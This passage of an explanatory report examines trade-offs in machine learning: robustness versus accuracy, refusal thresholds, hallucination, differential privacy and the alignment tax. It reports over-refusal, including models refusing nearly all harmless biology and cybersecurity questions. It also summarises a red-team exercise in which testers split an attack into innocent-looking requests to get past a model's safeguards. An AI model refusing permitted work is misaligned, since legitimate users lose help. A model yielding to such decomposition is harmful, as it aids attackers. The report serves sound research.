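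The ordinary accuracies also come from many sources with different training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original recipes instead of improved later ones, which probably makes the gap look smaller. No robust model in the comparison is newer than 2024. The robust and ordinary networks often differ in more than adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect as a controlled comparison of two copies of one network would.

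Even so, the loss of accuracy appears in all four groups and in nearly every matched pair, so it is unlikely to be an accident of matching. The loss also shrank over time, as the average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The earlier models were therefore well short of the accuracy that robust models could reach. The most robust ImageNet model is 78.8% accurate on unaltered images and 62.1% accurate under attack, while the best ordinary model is 91.0% accurate on unaltered images.

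Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the one that came closest to the best ordinary model in accuracy was 4.27 points behind. It combines two classifiers, one robust and one not. Using separate classifiers for robustness and accuracy reduces the conflict between them, much as a throat pump reduces the conflict between running and breathing in monitor lizards, but the system still has to select which classifier to rely on for each image.

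### Too little data, or the wrong training

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a network may be unable to learn it from the available examples. Prach and Lampert used another kind of invented data to prove that this can happen. Each example has a list of large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The class depends on the combination of large features according to an arbitrary rule, like a lookup table. The tiny feature is also enough on its own to determine the class.

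An ordinary classifier is always right because it can read the label from a tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn a lookup table that gives the label for each combination of large features. For a million training examples, the construction uses 26 large features, which can form about 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and the classifier has to guess the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. In this construction, the ordinary classifier's accuracy can't be used to judge how hard the robust task is.

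CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the 512 largest left only about 2% of the variation, too little for people to see much, but an ordinary network trained on the rest was about 85% accurate. With only the 16 largest components, which hold 72% of the variation, an ordinary network was 43% accurate. Much of the information that helps a network classify new images is therefore in faint patterns that a small attack can overwrite.

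With the amount of computation held constant, each time Prach and Lampert doubled the number of training images, the share of test images that a network was guaranteed to classify correctly under attack rose by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less. The trade-off was not due to the network's design, since one architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending on the loss they trained it with, but they could not get both from the same training run.

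Better training can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues used dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. On the house numbers, adding dropout to one robust training method raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, the earlier network had not reached the best possible combination of the two. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.7%.

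These results suggest that the accuracy loss on small image sets comes mainly from a shortage of data, with imperfect training as a contributor. They do not rule out a conflict between accuracy and resistance to adversarial inputs in the images themselves. Training a network on ten times as much data might close the gap, or its accuracy might level off below that of ordinary networks. Experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 are too small to show which would happen.

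### Too few parameters

Smoothness may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured it by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. They proved that a function with *p* parameters that closely fits *n* examples in *d* dimensions must have, apart from constants and slowly growing factors,

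*L* ≥ √(*nd* / *p*)

A model needs roughly *n* parameters to fit *n* examples, but roughly *nd* to fit them smoothly, where *d* is the dimension of the inputs. Making the fitted function ten times smoother takes a hundred times as many parameters.

The proof uses the fact that, in high-dimensional space, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point. If the labels are partly random, the probability that a given smooth function matches them all is therefore only about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can produce roughly exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

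Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with earlier experiments on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in perhaps only 15 to 150 independent ways, so by this law a network would need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at about three million. The same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative.

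The universal law of robustness links robustness to network size rather than accuracy, so it describes an allocation constraint. Only a large enough network can both fit the data closely and be smooth. The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them with less error than the noise alone would cause, in effect memorising some of the noise. It may not apply if training stops before the fit is this close. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several other assumptions, including that the examples are independent and that the output is a single number, but it still concerns functions that fit noisy labels this closely.

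A lack of capacity does not seem to be the immediate obstacle on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained smooth networks that classified nearly all the training images correctly, even under attack, but did much worse on new images. A network with too few parameters would have failed on the training images too. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to matter once there is far more data, which is consistent with the law, since the number of parameters it requires grows with the number of examples.

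### Interference between features

Attackers can also exploit superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap by 0.03 with the feature an attacker wants to imitate. If the attacker raises each of them by just 0.01, together they add 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3 to the target feature's reading. Ordinary inputs rarely do this, because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel.

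*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tested the idea in small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. When the researchers changed the data so that the networks packed in more features, they generally became easier to attack. When the researchers used adversarial training instead, the networks stored fewer features. In the example they examined closely, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Changing either the packing or the robustness therefore affected the other, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation.

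If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network of fixed size can become robust only by giving up some features to protect the rest. The evidence from a real image network is indirect, because nobody can yet count all the features in such a network. The researchers instead trained a second network to break the image network's activity down into separate features. This worked better on robust networks, as one would expect if they used less superposition, but robust networks might also be easier to describe for some other reason.

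Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled interference more directly. They trained small networks to identify the largest of several totals and passed the information through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it was narrower, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the input closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features. Networks with similar overlaps were also vulnerable to the same attacks, which may help explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another.

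Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into image classifiers. When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with wider layers, so most of those networks' vulnerability must have had another source. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable.

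The wider networks were also more accurate, reaching 89.3% with ten dimensions compared with 58.7% with two. Adding dimensions therefore improved accuracy while reducing interference, although it required a wider layer. To the extent that superposition explains the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers, the gap should narrow as networks grow, whereas a gap caused by a conflict in the data would not.

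### Larger models and more data

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Their attacks changed colours, laid patterns over the image, or replaced photographs with drawings and other artistic versions. Attacks succeeded 13.4 percentage points less often on models with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points less often on models trained on ten times as much data. The second difference fell to about 0.5 points after they accounted for larger models usually being trained on more data.

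Zimmerli and colleagues measured something different from Prach and Lampert, who found that data mattered most, so the two results may not conflict. Prach and Lampert trained networks to withstand every change below a tiny limit, using at most tens of thousands of original photographs in their main experiments. Zimmerli and colleagues tested finished models, most of them trained on millions or billions of images, on visible changes that nobody had optimised against the particular model. The quality of the data also varied. Only 10.3% of attacks succeeded against one model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 142 million carefully selected images, slightly fewer than against models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web.

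Scale has not removed the problem of tiny, optimised changes to inputs. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CIFAR-10 by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose with network size and the amount of artificial training data but was projected to level off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors came from attacks that altered the image so much that people misread it too. No classifier should be expected to recover the original label in those cases, so a robust accuracy of 100% may be the wrong target.

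Attacks on language models are different because an attacker can rewrite a whole request or add text to it, and no small limit on the change guarantees that its meaning stays the same. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, using more computation for attacks helped the attacker more than the same increase in defensive training helped the defender. But larger models gained more from defensive training, so increasing model size might eventually favour the defender.

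### More computation at the time of use

A model can also gain some robustness by using more computation for each answer. One method for images, randomised smoothing, adds different random noise to several thousand copies of an image, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. Prach and Lampert note that this gives a statistical guarantee of robustness but makes the classifier much slower. The usual comparison of accuracy and robustness leaves out this extra time.

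Language models can use extra computation to reason longer before they answer. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less against altered images, where the success rate of attacks on one of OpenAI's reasoning models fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

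McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning cannot help a model that has already misread the image. They compared three versions of a model that answers questions about pictures, with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. An attacker altered the picture to force a particular reply, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured how unlikely the forced reply still was after 300 steps of the attack, so a higher score means more resistance. The instruction raised the score of the extensively trained version from 12.4 to 21.1, but raised that of the moderately trained version only from 7.0 to 7.2. The version without adversarial training gave the attacker's reply.

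The same pattern appeared in a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning gave it little extra protection until the part that processes images was adversarially trained, and then it helped considerably. In these experiments, extra computation at the time of use added to the benefit of adversarial training but did not replace it, so a developer who relies on extra computation to protect against adversarial images may still have to accept any loss of accuracy that the training causes.

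## Limits set by missing information: refusals, guesses and privacy

Missing information creates trade-offs that would remain even in a network with unlimited parameters and perfect training, because extra computation can only help a model use the information it has. A model often has to respond when the user's intent is unclear or when the fact the user wants was missing from the data it received. A developer may also deliberately limit what a model can learn from any one person's data.

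### One threshold, two kinds of error

Over-refusal occurs when a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program that could be mistaken for one about killing an animal.

Suppose an AI system gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request that scores above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests follow the same curve shifted up to a higher average, *d*. To catch 95% of harmful requests, the system needs a threshold of *d* minus 1.645. If *d* is 2, the threshold is 0.355, and 36% of harmless requests score above it. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly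 refuses.

| Harmful requests caught | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% | 4.7% |

Each column traces a curve. Lowering the threshold moves the system along that curve, so it catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. If a developer makes the system better at telling the two apart, *d* increases and the curve shifts, so both kinds of error can fall.

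Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a system with *d* = 4 catches 95% of harmful requests, it wrongly refuses about ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

A more capable model can work out that a "python process" is a program, because the text contains enough information. But when two people send identical text for different purposes, the text alone is not enough to tell their purposes apart. If 1,000 people ask the same question and ten of them intend harm, answering helps all ten, and refusing turns away the other 990. Like the robustness theorem for invented data, this limit applies to every classifier that sees only the text.

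Attackers can also leave their purpose out of their requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software attacks. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions eventually produced a working attack, though a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps. When the testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

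### Wrongful refusals in practice

Anthropic tested its models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It ran each test with and without its consumer product's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. In each cell, the first figure is the result without the prompt and the second is the result with it.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
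|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

The prompt raised both rates in all four models, although their parameters stayed the same. Under the bell-curve model, the prompt seems to have mostly moved the models along their curves. Sonnet 5's figures correspond to a *d* of about 4.4 without the prompt and 4.6 with it, and Opus 5's to 4.9 and 4.8. Fable 5.1, however, was on a better curve than Sonnet 5, since it did better on both measures with the prompt.

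These refusal rates are low partly because Anthropic tested without the separate classifiers that screen requests in its products. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with the classifiers on. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifiers account for only part of the difference, because these prompts are also harder than Anthropic's.

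Biology is especially difficult because a question about a dangerous organism may come from someone developing a vaccine. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless research prompts to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in the whole test, which also included less innocent prompts, so its lack of wrongful refusals doesn't show that it can tell the two kinds apart. Reframing the same prompts in one particular way raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate from 0% to 31.1% and Amazon Nova Pro's from 0.6% to 86.7%.

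In December, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Newer models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than older ones. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), researchers asked models to judge pieces of text while playing someone from a particular social group. Wrongful refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose in Google's Gemma 2 series. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused 7.71% of the time when judging politeness and 13.18% when judging offensiveness.

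Recent releases include both kinds of movement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that on cybersecurity coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, as would happen with a stricter threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter threshold to users flagged as potentially high risk.

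Developers may also choose a stricter threshold for a more capable model, because it could do more damage with each harmful request it accepts. Anthropic gave this reason for keeping a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers. These classifiers blocked less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. So a model may be better at recognising harm and still turn away more legitimate users.

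Fable 5 had been stricter still. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

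Developers can do more than adjust the threshold. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which train a model to help as much as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. Developers can also find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting gives Anthropic information that the request alone may not contain, but Anthropic can still make mistakes, and vetting doesn't help legitimate users who have not applied.

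### Facts a model could not learn

Missing information also leads models to state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, a guess will be right about once in 365 tries. The model can be sure to avoid an error only by abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know".

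A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model faces such questions. The chance that the next item in a random sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer version allows for questions and for abstentions. For arbitrary facts and *N* training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

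error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *c*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, not counting abstentions, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so the error rate is at least 18% minus *c*. With a million examples, the third term is about 12% and the bound becomes weak.

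The last term, *c*, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, *c* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur. Pre-training tends to keep *c* small, because if that total were too high or too low, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

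The bound comes from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a judge that accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is now the total number of false statements. We test the judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so the share of false statements it accepts cannot exceed the total probability the model gives to falsehoods. If it rejects many true statements, a calibrated model must be putting the missing probability on other rejected statements, and most of those are false. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

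error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − *V*/*E* − *c*

where *V* is the number of valid statements. If nothing distinguishes true from false, the judge is wrong about half the time, and the model's error rate approaches 100%.

More capable models avoid some of the errors that this inequality covers. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Reasoning was enough here because the question contained the answer, but a model can't work out a random birthday by reasoning.

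A finished product can avoid hallucination despite the bound. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so *c* is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Post-training can likewise teach a model to abstain more often than its training text does, though it then leaves more questions unanswered.

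### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine worked this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

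*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 30. One model guesses on those 30, and the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Usual score | Score with a 75% target |
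|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | −8 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The second model gives three fewer correct answers but also 27 fewer false ones. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when a model lacks the information to answer, but the usual score counts only the three lost correct answers. A developer who trains and selects models by that score will push them towards guessing, even when users would prefer the second model.

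A similar shift appears in Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. By that measure, Mythos 5.1 only moved along the trade-off curve, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers would show an improvement.

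A web search can supply a fact the model never learned, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

### What privacy costs

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a tiny chance of failure, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how much each example can change the parameters and adding random noise to every update. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on adversarial attacks.)

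*VaultGemma* (2025), by Google's VaultGemma Team, describes a language model with a billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is 2, and each protected example is a passage of 1,024 tokens. Since *e*² is about 7.4, a single passage can make any answer at most about 7.4 times as likely. If someone's birthday appears in only one passage, a model trained without that passage would have a 1 in 365 chance of giving the right date, and training with it can raise that chance only to about 2%. A model trained with differential privacy therefore cannot learn a fact that appears only once, however many parameters it has.

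The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 |

The loss is greatest on general knowledge, which depends most on individual facts. The two models also differ in training data and method, so privacy may not account for all of the loss. The VaultGemma Team puts the model's overall performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. In return, the team detected no memorisation. When they gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it did not reproduce the next 50 even approximately, while every earlier or later Gemma model they tested sometimes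 did.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were accurate, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has more parameters than VaultGemma but used the same mixture of training data. VaultGemma often stated something false instead of leaving out what it had not learned. They found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next tokens, which may make wrong answers more likely. They did not try training the models to abstain, so some of these false claims may be avoidable.

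They also tested how often a small model must see a fact to learn it under differential privacy. The facts were fictional, such as the capital of an invented place. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 900 times over the whole training run.

So large a loss must come from the training method or the small scale of the experiment, not from the definition of differential privacy. At an ε of 13, one example may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 400,000, so the guarantee would allow a model to learn a fact it had seen once. A better training method might therefore avoid the loss. By contrast, the 2% ceiling for a birthday at an ε of 2 follows from the guarantee itself.

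More data and computation can reduce how much private training weakens a model's general skills. The noise in each update does not grow with the number of examples, so it matters less when the batch is larger. VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 passages for each update. Grammar and common knowledge appear in many of them, so their combined signal can outweigh the noise, but the signal from a fact in a single passage is too weak to do so.

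Developers can also apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning a model on sensitive data. Ramesh and colleagues found that doing this with a 6-billion-parameter model did not significantly disturb what it had learned in pre-training, but the model learned new facts less well than with ordinary fine-tuning. On articles about recent AI topics, accuracy was 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. This approach leaves the original training data unprotected, so it suits cases where only the fine-tuning data are sensitive.

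### Comparison with physical limits in biology

An iguana with a monitor lizard's throat pump could probably breathe well while running, so its limit depends on how its body is arranged. Other limits hold however the body is arranged. Because light spreads out as it passes through a pupil, an eye with a 3-millimetre pupil cannot separate two points less than about 2 millimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres. A finer retina or a larger brain would not help, because the light reaching the retina no longer carries the detail.

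A model is in a similar position when it has only the text of a request, or no record of someone's birthday. Making the model more capable removes errors caused by misusing the information it has, but not errors caused by missing information. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors should therefore come from missing information, and further training will do less to reduce them.

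The eye's limit applies to a given pupil at a given distance, so an animal can see more detail by walking closer. Vetting users and searching the web similarly give an AI system information from outside. Differential privacy leaves less room for this because the developer has withheld the information on purpose. A hospital could keep patients' records in a separate database and let the model read one only for authorised staff. The model could then answer questions about a patient without having learned the answers in training, but the patient's privacy would depend on the hospital's access controls, which the mathematical guarantee does not cover.

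## Forgetting and the cost of safety training

When developers train a finished network on something new, it often gets worse at something it could already do. Researchers call this forgetting. Safety training usually comes late in development, so forgetting is an obvious possible cause of the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when developers make it safer.

An old ability can decline for two reasons when a system gains a new one. The new ability may displace the old one, so the gain causes the loss. Or nothing may maintain the old ability any more, so it declines alongside the gain but not because of it. Biologists who study the diets of microbes draw the same distinction, and *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* calls the first cause functional interference and the second mutational degradation. Only functional interference is a trade-off,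 but the two causes can't be distinguished by testing the old ability before and after the change.

### Bacteria that lost their unused diets

In an experiment begun by the biologist Richard Lenski, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have lived since 1988 in flasks where glucose is almost the only food they can use. After 20,000 generations the bacteria competed about 70% better on glucose, but an early test suggested that they had become much worse at using other foods. Cooper (2014) notes in *The Origins of Specialization* that the losses were similar across populations, which suggested trade-offs, because random damage should have affected each population differently.

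The early test used a dye to measure respiration. Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated it in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, and the bacteria also seemed to have got worse on glucose, the one food on which they had certainly improved. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly on a range of foods. The table counts the combinations of strain and food in which growth was faster or slower than in the ancestor.

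| Generations and strains | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, all strains | 165 | 99 |
| 50,000, all strains | 119 | 167 |
| 50,000, normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000, high mutation rate | 39 | 115 |

For the first 20,000 generations, as the bacteria got better at growing on glucose, they more often than not got better at growing on other foods too. Losses on other foods came later, mostly in populations whose DNA repair had broken down, raising their mutation rate up to about a hundredfold. If adapting to glucose had required these losses, they should have appeared early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and also in populations with normal mutation rates. Mutations that damage unused genes do no harm in a flask of glucose, so selection does not remove them, and they build up faster when the mutation rate is higher.

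A test at a lower temperature supported this explanation. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and cooling can partly offset this. When Leiby and Marx cooled the 50,000-generation strains from 37 °C to 30 °C, the high-mutation strains regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely. The other strains regained it in only 6 of 23 such cases.

A few of the losses look like trade-offs. Every population soon lost the ability to use the sugar ribose, and growth on maltose also tended to decline. Leiby and Marx caution that only experiments on individual mutations can establish the cause of any particular loss.

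A neural network, like an organism, can lose an old ability that is no longer maintained, but the damage comes from training updates for the new task rather than from random mutations. Gradient training leaves a parameter alone if it has no effect on the new task, except that some training recipes slightly shrink all parameters. But abilities share parameters, and training on the new task changes the shared ones regardless of what else those parameters do.

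### When one task's gradient harms another

Let *g*_A be the gradient of the loss on an old task A, and *g*_B the gradient of the loss on a new task B. A training step on B changes the parameters by −η*g*_B, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by about

−η *g*_A · *g*_B

The dot product *g*_A · *g*_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Training on B lowers the loss on A if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

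In a network with two parameters, the loss gradients for tasks A and B might be *g*_A = (1, 0) and *g*_B = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so a gradient step on B with learning rate η raises A's loss by 0.5η. It lowers B's loss by η *g*_B · *g*_B, or 1.25η.

Gradient projection removes the part of the step that harms A. It subtracts from *g*_B the component that lies along *g*_A:

(−0.5, 1) − (−0.5) × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

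A step along (0, 1) leaves A's loss unchanged to first order, so any remaining change shrinks with the square of the step size. B's loss falls by η instead of 1.25η, so a fifth of the progress on B is lost. In general, the share lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is small when they are nearly at right angles and reaches 100% when they point in opposite directions.

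A negative dot product therefore does not show that the tasks trade off. In the example, changing the parameters by η × (−0.1, −1) lowers A's loss by 0.1η and B's by 0.95η. Some small step will improve both tasks unless the gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero. The gradients were exactly opposed in the one-parameter network at the start of this report when *w* lay between 1 and 3. Until a network reaches such a point, it has slack, and any forgetting comes from the choice of step.

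### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Networks can usually learn a task in many ways, some of which preserve more of what the network already knew. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming.

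The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of old-task and new-task performance each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same difference.

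To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered the second task by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

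Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns 60% probability to "4", 20% to the other even digits (including 5% to "0") and 20% to odd digits. It can become perfect at the task by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the rest, so that "4" gets 75% and the other even digits 25%. It would do equally well if training examples taught it to answer "0" for every even digit. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is 0.22 for the first change and 3.0 for the second.

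Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it samples the network's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards the answers in the examples, even if they are very different from its own. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the successful solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

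In the small network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter change accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a network on the answers of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than its teacher. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the algorithm.

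It is still unclear why a larger shift on the new task damages performance on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues mention interference between internal representations and limited capacity as possible causes, and they did not test the largest models or every kind of reinforcement learning. Even so, models that were equally good at the new task had forgotten very different amounts, so most of the forgetting under supervised fine-tuning was not necessary for learning the new skill.

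### Measuring the alignment tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

where θ stands for the model's parameters before or after safety training and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the same difference for reasoning tests but count it as zero if the model improves.

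This formula describes one training run. Whether safety must cost capability depends on a different quantity, the smallest tax that any method could achieve at a given level of safety *s*:

unavoidable tax = Φ(θ_before) − the highest Φ(θ) of any reachable model with safety of at least *s*

The capability loss measured after safety training is only an upper limit on the unavoidable loss. If one method lowers a model's score by 30 points and another lowers it by 5 at the same level of safety, at least 25 of the 30 points were avoidable.

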